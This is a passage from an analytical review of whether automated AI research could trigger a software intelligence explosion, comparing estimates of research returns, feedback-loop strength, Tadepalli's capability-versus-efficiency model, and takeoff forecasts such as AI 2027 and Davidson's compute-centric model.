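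| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and others | Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Erdil and others | Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Erdil and others | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil and others | Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | |
| Erdil and others | Solving logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | about 1.3 | |
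| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | about 1.9 | |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software as a whole | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges are wide. Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI, and only one of their three 90% intervals, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The others start at 0.73 and 0.38. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on weak data and that experiments would do most to improve it.

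Forethought then adjusts the historical figures by judgement. It thinks r could be up to twice as high when improvements after the main training run are included, and perhaps twice as high again with new capabilities. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, and a software intelligence explosion would not have that growth. These adjustments are as large as the differences between the estimates.

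Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how fast progress might accelerate. Averaging the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress becomes ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

That timetable depends heavily on λ. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress, the opposite of stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. Reaching the tenfold pace then takes about three years and a million-fold improvement in software, compared with 17 months and a few hundredfold improvement on the paper's figures. The data constrain r better than λ and β separately, so they are a poor guide to how sudden an explosion would be.

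### Why the past may be a poor guide

Like Forethought, Chan and colleagues warn that growing compute may have made historical estimates of r too high, since some of the gains credited to research effort may have depended on the extra chips. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small gains when it uses little. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that pre-training efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5 for small ones.

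They also describe an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either software quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is 100 and software quality rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles. If software quality then rises from 100 to a million, capability stays the same until the company buys more chips. The real limit is probably milder. Researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models only because they expected ever larger computers, and if compute stopped growing, they might find other methods that improve capability with a fixed amount of compute.

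Another weakness is how Ho and Whitfill count researchers. They use the number of people who have published in a field, which leaves out anyone who contributed from a neighbouring field and treats an outstanding researcher like any other author. The resulting error could go in either direction.

More fundamentally, economists have tested the equation mostly on fields that grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve far faster growth and a workforce unlike any in the data. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that language models produce) a day. In one test of AI research ability, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (with a range of 2 million to 200 million) if expert-level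 AI needed no more computing power than today's models. Some research steps have to be done one after another, so a workforce that large may help less than the equation implies.

A frontier training run can last three months or more, and a company cannot use the model for research until it is trained. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this delay makes runaway growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Progress can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Even if it doesn't, growth could still be faster than exponential. Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten the loop, for example by using a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to make a run three times shorter and the model ten times larger. Companies could also improve a finished model without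 retraining it from the start. It is unclear how much time either method could save.

The estimates of r could be too low because they count better AI only as more researchers. If better AI also brings new abilities, research effort would grow faster than software efficiency, and an explosion could happen even where the historical r is below 1.

### How strong the loop is now

All these estimates describe a laboratory in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is at a laboratory where people still do much of it. They divide the loop into three links: better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better software. The strength of the loop is the product of the three links' elasticities. If that product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without growth in compute or human staff,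 which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

For the first link, they use Epoch AI's data, in which doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. The link from effort to software is again r, but effort now includes experiment compute as well as labour. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year.

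They have almost no data on the middle link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. Each extra ECI point would have to add at least 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Over 4.5 points, gains of this size compound to roughly a doubling. This means that software twice as good must double research effort, as in the toy model.

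When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. In the system card for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They also consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. Research effort includes experiment compute as well as labour, so it does not quadruple when staff become four times as productive. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the gain falls to about 5% a point.

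But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. The early models in this period helped little, so most of the gain probably came with the later ones. If staff really became four times as productive and the whole gain came within the last nine points, the return over those nine points would already be 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising and see signs of this in OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute going to coding agents. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

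Their threshold also depends on how fast software has been improving, and the estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table shows the threshold recalculated for different rates, under their assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
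| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

At ten times a year, the 9% return would be enough, and the same survey would suggest that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. If the use of agents has made research effort grow faster than threefold a year, all the thresholds are too low. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They describe the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the model's most uncertain relationship.

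A loop stronger than 1 might also weaken again. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only the processes that make up half of a model's training cost, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to improve some parts of training much sooner than others. The low-level code that runs on chips may have little room to improve: if it already uses half of what the chips can do, its efficiency can at most double. The acceleration could also stay narrow. If AI improved quickly only at tasks with a clear score, the wider economy would change little.

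### Loops through chips and the economy

AI can speed up its own development through hardware as well as software. More capable AI earns money that pays for more chips, and it can help design the chips and the factories that make them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs both better chip technology and more chip production. Either of the last two could happen even if the software feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself.

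*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such loops as an innovation network, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

A simplified version of this condition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper is that the strengths of the separate loops must add up to more than 1. If, for illustration, the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through revenue, chips and data add 0.5, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates even though no loop could sustain it alone. The economic loops are slower because a company can use better software almost immediately but may wait years for a new chip factory.

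In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Output then heads towards infinity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. However, the full automation of software research, which the simulation takes as given, is the step with the least evidence.

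### The assumption that divides the forecasts

In a guest essay for the economist Noah Smith's blog, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies a much smaller gap. It gives a return of 9% where 15% is needed, so the loop has about 0.6 times the required strength and would have to become about 1.7 times stronger.

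The choice of evidence can explain much of the difference. Using Kwa's 1.77-fold research speed-up instead of the staff survey's fourfold figure lowers the return to 3.6% per ECI point. The loop would then have to be 4.3 times stronger, which is close to the lower end of Naam's range. At the upper end, AI would have increased research effort by only about 28% over the 16 points. That is hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion that AI probably accounts for most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, though METR measured a later period.

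Naam is sceptical partly because of how much help agents still need. At OpenAI, they completed only 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes without human intervention. According to Anthropic's data, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of R&D tasks, but Naam points out that the company reports no tasks in its fully autonomous category. Claude leads 26% of the work, which Chan and colleagues describe as autonomous with only high-level human supervision. Both descriptions can be true, but they give very different impressions of how close Anthropic is to full automation.

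Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, agree that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold. They expect an explosion to become possible once AI can do all of the research, because AI labour will then grow in proportion to software. Naam also expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but thinks it will face diminishing returns and will not run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

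The forecasts therefore differ mainly in how much research effort they expect to gain from better software. Suppose that 1% more AI labour increases total research effort by s%, and that AI labour grows in step with software. The strength of the loop is then r multiplied by s. While people do most of the work, s is small and the loop is weak, whatever r is. With full automation and no shortage of compute, s rises to 1. If r is 1.9, progress becomes self-sustaining once s passes 0.53, well before AI does everything. If r is 1.2, s has to reach 0.83, so a few tasks that still need people, or a limited supply of chips for experiments, could prevent self-sustaining progress. If r is 0.8, even full automation is not enough.

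Naam's figure of 5 to 10 applies to the loop as it is now, while Chan and colleagues and the simulation by Davidson and colleagues describe a loop in which s has reached 1. Both sides should expect a weak loop today, so observing one is little evidence about a fully automated laboratory. The estimates of r are also little evidence about when such a laboratory will exist. If s reached 1 and progress still slowed, Naam would be right about diminishing returns.

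Companies could measure how close they are to a self-sustaining loop by tracking the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, though none publishes it. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, this share roughly equals s, because a company that spends sensibly spends more on the inputs that contribute more. They also cite data suggesting that quality matters more than the toy model allows, since doubling software efficiency would make each AI researcher worth two to four of the old ones. If so, and if r is 1, the loop would become self-sustaining when AI researchers took up between half and all of the research budget.

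The range from half to all shows how much the result depends on what better software provides. A company can use it to run more copies of the same AI or to train a more capable one, and A combines both improvements into one number. Existing estimates of r measure the cost of training a model to a given level, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running them. Chan and colleagues call it "currently unclear" how to weigh the two.

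## A model that separates what AI can do from how cheaply it does it

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, published a model in October 2026 that distinguishes between the gain from running more copies of an AI and the gain from training a more capable one. He treats AI research as a long list of tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, so it rises if a new model can debug a failed training run and the old one could not. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, so it rises if the same chips can run twice as many debugging agents.

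According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped improve the software that runs its models for customers, which cut the cost of running them by 20%. If the saving also applies to OpenAI's own research agents, the same budget pays for 25% more of them.

Most earlier models, including those behind the estimates of r, combine capability and efficiency into one number, so they imply that enough first-year students would match Alec Radford as a researcher.

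### Output when AI can do part of the work

Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks. L is the amount of human research labour. X is the amount of AI labour, counted as the number of researchers it could replace on the tasks it can do. If the laboratory divides its people and chips among the tasks as well as possible, its research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

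Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli assumes is below 1. The formula holds while α is below X/(L + X). Above that point, output is L + X.

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. The table's figures are illustrative, calculated from his formula using this value and one unit of human labour, and do not appear in his paper. If one unit were a laboratory's whole research staff, 10 units of AI labour would equal ten such staffs. Without AI, output would be 1.

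| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with 10 units of AI labour | Output with 100 units | Output with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | about 134,000 |

Ten times as much AI labour raises output only from about 4.3 to 5.5 when half the tasks are automated, because people still have to do the other half. When 90% are automated, it raises output from about 11 to 68.

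The last column shows the maximum output possible while people do the remaining tasks. It equals L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), which is also the limit in Kwa's formula for a single researcher. If σ were zero, this maximum would fall to 2 in the 50% row, as in Amdahl's law. If the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August counts as automated, even unlimited AI labour would multiply output by only about 2.2.

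That is probably too pessimistic, because in the model AI either can do a task or contributes nothing to it. R would therefore leave out most of the help that Anthropic's staff described to METR.

### Why progress needs both gains

Tadepalli uses the same growth equation as Chan and colleagues, with R as the research effort. He assumes that when the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ%. Compute and human staff stay fixed. A software intelligence explosion then happens only if both of these conditions hold:

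λη / β > 1

λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

The ratio with η is the efficiency returns, which is the same measure as r but for the cost of running an AI instead of training one. The ratio with μ is the capability returns, or how many times the limit in the table's last column doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The smaller ratio determines whether progress keeps accelerating in the long run.

If efficiency improves but capability does not, the laboratory moves from left to right along one row of the table. With half the tasks automated, it could never get past 5.9, however efficient its agents became. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which some parts of an activity become cheaper and the others end up accounting for nearly all of the cost. Progress also fades if capability keeps improving but the share of tasks left to humans shrinks too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder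 to find.

If capability improves but efficiency does not, the laboratory moves down a column. With 10 units of AI labour, automating 90% of the tasks instead of 50% raises output from 4.3 to 11, but automating 99% raises it no further. The chips can do as much work as ten human research staffs, and the laboratory's human staff supplies one more unit, so total labour is 11 units however the laboratory divides the tasks. Once AI can do more than about 91% of the tasks, spreading it across all the tasks it can do would put less labour into each than researchers put into each remaining task, so some researchers go back to work that AI could do. Because total labour can't grow, progress eventually slows as new ideas become harder to find.

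Both conditions concern the long run, so they can miss a large, temporary rise in research output. With 100 units of AI labour, raising automation from 50% to 90% increases research output about twelvefold with no gain in efficiency. Tadepalli deliberately defines an explosion to exclude such a rise if it later fades. A government preparing for the next two years might care more about the rise than about whether the acceleration lasts.

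### From time horizons to a rate of automation

Nobody outside AI companies can observe the share of research tasks that AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task. It weighted each kind by staff time and rated how far AI has automated it. But it publishes only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the list. Instead, he works out how fast the share is growing from METR's time horizons.

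He ranks tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them, and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He weights each task by the researchers' time it takes, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. For tasks longer than four hours, he assumes that working hours follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours spent on tasks longer than h is proportional to h^(−k).

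With this distribution, each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human work. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, which makes the fraction 60%. If people still had to do 50% of research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and a second to 8%. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Following Whitfill and colleagues, Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. Only that share counts here, because an intelligence explosion with fixed compute could not draw on the rest. On these figures, software progress alone reduces the remaining human work by about two thirds a year.

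The estimate of k depends on very few tasks. METR's suite contains 96 tasks with measured human completion times, and only 15 took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead of four, k drops to 0.52 and each doubling automates 30% of the remaining work. Data from METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers give a k of 1.87, which means each doubling automates 73%. Even with k at 0.52, the capability returns would be about 1.4 if nothing else changed, so the condition would still hold.

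The assumption that a single task length can separate what AI can do from what it can't is more doubtful. If METR's tasks were a fair sample of AI research, a model with a 16-hour horizon, such as Mythos Preview, could do about 88% of the work, far more than the share Claude leads at Anthropic. Tadepalli needs only the horizon's growth rate, which could be right even if the measured lengths are badly wrong. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also relies on the trend and argues that its forecast would hold even if the absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten.

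The variation in AI's success across kinds of work is harder to set aside. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. That last kind of work directly affects efficiency, so AI may be weakest at some of the tasks that matter most in Tadepalli's model.

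Ideas also fit the assumption badly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers responsible for pre-training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding assistant Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. An idea may take only an afternoon, so the length of the task can hardly explain why people had been the ones doing this work.

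Tadepalli also argues that it does not matter whether one uses the horizon for 50% or 80% success, because METR found the same doubling time for both. Naam disputes that real work follows the benchmark trend, and the two horizons do grow at different rates in the curves fitted earlier to OpenAI's success rates. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew fast enough to give capability returns of about 3, close to Tadepalli's estimate, but the 80% horizon grew so slowly that the returns would fall below 1. Those curves are crude, and Infobae reports that OpenAI warned researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. But if an agent must be reliable before a laboratory can leave a task to it, the capability condition is much less certain to hold than the benchmark suggests.

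### Results

To estimate each kind of returns, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of what improved by the growth rate of research staff, which he puts at about 2.4-fold a year. For capability, he also divides by 1 − σ, because the tasks left to people limit output more when other tasks cannot replace them. He then repeats the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

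| | Central estimate | Median of the draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, a result Tadepalli considers more robust than the 49%. The central estimate for capability is well above the median because his preferred values for k and σ lie towards the top of the ranges he draws from.

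An explosion at the central estimate would build up very slowly. When efficiency limits progress and researchers do not duplicate one another's work, returns of 1.07 mean that each doubling of cumulative research makes progress only about 5% faster. Efficiency would have to improve more than a quadrillion-fold for progress to become ten times as fast. Returns of 0.99 would produce an equally gradual slowdown. The threshold for an explosion falls in the middle of the draws, but progress would be nearly the same for years in many draws on either side of it.

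The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, especially for the rate of efficiency progress. He combines four estimates of that rate, giving half the weight to the fall in the cost of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The other three estimates concern training costs and share the remaining weight equally. The last column below shows the efficiency returns each estimate would give by itself, using his figure for staff growth.

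| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image recognition model to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Gains in language model training that do not depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |
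| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5 times | 1.07 |

If Tadepalli had used only the GPQA Diamond figure, the efficiency condition would have held in roughly three quarters of the draws instead of 56%. That figure has the advantage of measuring the cost of running AI, but it covers a small set of open models from April 2024 to November 2025. His data on staff growth start in late 2022, so the ratio also compares different periods. The draws don't account for errors in the model itself or for any changes in AI development since the data were collected.

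The draws show which measurement would help most. Among the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, none is an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. AI companies could work out this rate from their own records by tracking how much compute each new model needs to do a fixed set of research tasks.

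### Where superhuman skill goes

Capability and efficiency both belong mainly to the multiplier view, although capability may look like the new-ability view. Tadepalli's list contains only tasks that people can do, which excludes anything no human team could do in a practical time. AI gains capability when it takes over more of the listed tasks, and efficiency when it does them at lower cost. The training method in the earlier example, based on patterns across tens of thousands of old runs, could enter the model only as a very good result on a human task such as proposing training methods.

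Within each task, Tadepalli's model counts better results as greater efficiency, so an AI that does the task superbly is equivalent to one that does it adequately for much less money. This is reasonable for writing a script that either works or fails, but much less so for choosing a research direction, because a thousand mediocre proposals may not contain one as good as the best researcher's. Tadepalli admits that his own objection to the standard model also applies here, but he finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

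The efficiency data measure how far the cost of reaching a fixed GPQA Diamond score has fallen. An AI with better research taste than any person might not change that cost at all, although the model would count its taste as a large efficiency gain. The estimated efficiency returns of 1.07 are therefore based almost entirely on AI doing the same work with less compute. If superhuman taste appeared and kept improving, the true returns could be well above 1.07.

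Tadepalli says his model omits an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which matters a great deal in AI 2027. His results can support the claim that faster and cheaper human-style research might be enough for an explosion, but they are not evidence against the view that progress depends on new superhuman abilities, even in the draws where progress fades.

### Experiments, full automation and policy

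In the model, compute is used only to run AI researchers. A laboratory whose research output rises from 11 to 68 would have many more ideas to test, but the formula leaves out the chips needed to test them. Whitfill and Wu could not determine whether labour can replace experiments. If it cannot, most of that increase would be lost.

Tadepalli allows for experiments only in the upper end of his range for the growth of research inputs. Counting experiment compute as an input makes inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Past efficiency gains then took more input to achieve, so the efficiency returns fall to 0.8. If every draw used that growth rate, fewer than a third would be explosions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute,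 and with both. In a 2026 note for METR, two of them list experiments, data, training compute and inference compute among the things that could make an acceleration die out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

The model also never reaches full automation, because each advance removes only a fraction of the remaining human tasks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from the opposite assumption, that AI already does all the research. An advantage of Tadepalli's approach is that outsiders can observe the speed of automation today, whereas nobody has yet seen a fully automated laboratory. He says such a laboratory would need a different model. Setting α to 1 in his formula removes the capability condition and leaves the efficiency condition, which holds in 56% of the draws. On his data, then, full automation would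 not make an explosion much more likely.

Tadepalli concludes that governments that want to slow AI progress should prioritize slowing efficiency gains. In the model, an explosion requires efficiency returns above 1, however fast capability improves. At the central estimate, a cap that lowered efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion. Slowing capability gains would not affect long-run acceleration until capability returns fell below efficiency returns.

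A cap would be harder to achieve and less useful than the 6% suggests. If the returns were 2.52, the top of the 95% interval, a cap would have to lower them by about 60%, and regulators would not know the true figure. Lowering them from 1.07 to 1 would also change the pace of progress very little for years, since each doubling of research adds only 5% at 1.07. A cap would also be hard to define, because the model counts better work as efficiency. The cap would have to cover an AI that chose better experiments as well as one that cost less to run.

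The advice also applies to the long run, when capability no longer limits research. But while people still do much of the work, automating more tasks matters more than improving efficiency. According to the table, a company with 100 units of AI labour and half its tasks automated would gain only about 8% from unlimited efficiency, but would multiply its output twelvefold by automating 90% of the tasks. A government that wanted to prevent a sudden jump in the next few years would therefore have more reason to watch how quickly agents take over the remaining human work.

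## How each account changes takeoff forecasts

Knowing that a feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself is not enough to predict when AI will reach a given level. On the multiplier view, the date depends on how much research remains and how fast laboratories get through it, while on the new-ability view it depends on when AI acquires an ability it now lacks. The same news can therefore change one forecast much more than the other.

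### Dividing human years by the multiplier

A multiplier forecast starts with a list of milestones. The forecaster estimates how long people would take to get from each one to the next without AI's help, then divides by the progress multiplier.

AI 2027's takeoff forecast, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, uses four milestones. The first two are the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, which match a company's best people but are much faster and more numerous. The third is the superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than any person at AI research. If the best human researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, its work is worth 16 times the best human's. The fourth is artificial superintelligence, which has a similar lead at every cognitive task.

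Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate how long a fixed number of researchers, with fixed compute, would take to get from one milestone to the next without using AI to speed up their research. The table shows their median estimates, and the last column is a simplified calculation from those medians.

| Step | Years people alone would need | Multiplier at start and end | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
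| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

At a constant multiplier of 2, the four years in the first row would take two years. At a constant 5, they would take 0.8 years. But the multiplier rises as AI improves. If it rises from m₁ to m₂ by the same percentage for each equal share of the work, H human-only years take

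H (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

calendar years. With H at 4 and the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, the result is about 0.4 years, or just under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gives a median of 0.3 years. It includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time. Four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a combined median of 0.55 years.

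The three steps together turn 118 years of human research into about ten months. Nearly all of this speedup depends on multipliers that nobody has observed. At a constant multiplier of 2, roughly the pace METR measured at Anthropic, the same research would take 59 years. The estimates of how long humans alone would take are also extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even assuming, as they do, that a superhuman coder appears in March 2027, their 80% interval for the arrival of artificial superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

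The forecast also allows for undiscovered abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that getting from coder to researcher is a scientific problem, perhaps because AI needs a way to learn from far less data. They guess that people could solve it in about five years. Because this estimate is in human years, they can divide it by the multiplier as usual.

The 0.4 years depends on AI becoming a better researcher throughout the step, so that the multiplier climbs steadily from 5 to 25. If the missing ability arrived all at once at the end, the multiplier would stay at 5 until then, and the four human-only years would take 0.8 years. A sudden discovery can therefore make this step slower, even though people usually associate sudden discoveries with fast takeoff.

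### Waiting for a missing ability

Suppose takeoff requires an ability that no AI has, such as predicting the results of large training runs from small ones much better than people can, and that there is a 20% chance each year that some laboratory's AI acquires it. The chance that no AI has the ability after t years is 0.8^t, which falls to one half after about 3.1 years. There is a 10% chance that the ability arrives within about half a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than ten years.

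In this calculation, the median remaining wait is still 3.1 years even after three years without the ability. In a multiplier forecast, by contrast, three years of research complete part of a known amount of work, and a forecaster can check how much is left.

Nobody knows the yearly chance that the ability will appear. If a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, the chance for the first year is still 20%, but the likely wait ranges from about half a year to 31 years. A long wait is evidence for the lower figure, so after five years without the ability, the forecaster should put the chance for the sixth at about 9%.

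If progress depends on an ability AI still lacks, trends give less warning, because most tests measure things AI can already partly do. Benchmark scores and coding speed could rise smoothly whether the missing ability was one year away or ten. Better tests would help if weak versions of the ability appeared first, but it is already hard to build tests that keep up with existing abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

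A multiplier can shorten the wait. If the 20% chance applies to a year of research at the human pace, a multiplier of 2 means two years of research get done in one. The chance of success in the first year rises to 36%, and the median wait falls to about 1.6 years. A multiplier of 5 reduces the median to about seven and a half months. This works only if the discovery depends on the kind of research that AI speeds up. If the ability appears only in models trained with ten times as much compute, faster coding won't make it arrive much sooner.

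### Gradual and sudden takeoffs

One of the most detailed multiplier forecasts is Davidson's compute-centric model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published before AI 2027. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. Most of this period comes before what AI 2027 calls takeoff.

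Davidson's best guess is that the more capable AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the less capable one. In a simple version of the model, human investment alone multiplies effective compute by an average of about 3.2 a year, so this increase takes eight years. A more careful treatment of investment and its bottlenecks raises the time to 12 years. When AI also automates part of the research and the wider economy, the time falls to five years, so AI speeds up progress by an average factor of about 2.4.

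Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of about three years. This is lower than five years partly because, if fully capable AI is easy to train, the gap between it and less capable AI cannot be very large. He also thought AI research might be easier to automate than other work. He expected the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year.

The model assumes that capability improves continuously as researchers make software better, and that scaling up existing methods is enough to automate all cognitive work. Because this leaves out sudden advances, as well as delays in training and deploying AI, Davidson adjusted the results by judgement. His median forecast stayed at three years, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widened from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years. This is a reasonable way to handle what the model cannot represent,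 although the size of the adjustment rests on intuition.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He wrote that before anyone builds an AI with an extraordinary ability, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at the same thing, and people will already be using it. He therefore expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in one year. On this view, AI could still gain superhuman abilities, but the earlier, weaker versions would give some warning.

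Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which examines the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He took human evolution as evidence that these returns do not fall sharply, since better brains kept giving human ancestors an advantage. If the same holds for AI, the years humans would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI may not grow from 4 to 19 to 95, as they do in AI 2027. The argument's weakness is that natural selection works very differently from a laboratory and may have missed easy improvements that researchers would find first.

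In *Foom & Doom* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a purer version of the new-ability forecast. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and expects it to come from a more brain-like learning method that nobody has found yet. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work, or at most a year for thirty people. Forecasters would then have hardly any milestones to apply a multiplier to, and today's trends would matter mainly if faster research helped someone find the method sooner.

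In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give reasons to expect slower change in the economy as a whole. In their model, the tasks that still depend on people are "weak links" that hold back output, much like the slow tasks in Amdahl's law. Automation makes growth accelerate slowly, over decades.

If AI research has a weak link, a necessary task that only humans can do, that task would limit how much AI can multiply the speed of research. AI 2027 forecasts that AI will make progress in ten months that would take humans alone 118 years. With the multiplier limited to 5, the same progress would take about 24 years, and with a limit of 25, about five. But a task that AI cannot do is also a missing ability. The multiplier could stay near its limit for years and then rise abruptly when AI learned the task, so an economist's argument for slow growth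 is compatible with growth suddenly speeding up later.

### Coding and research taste as separate skills

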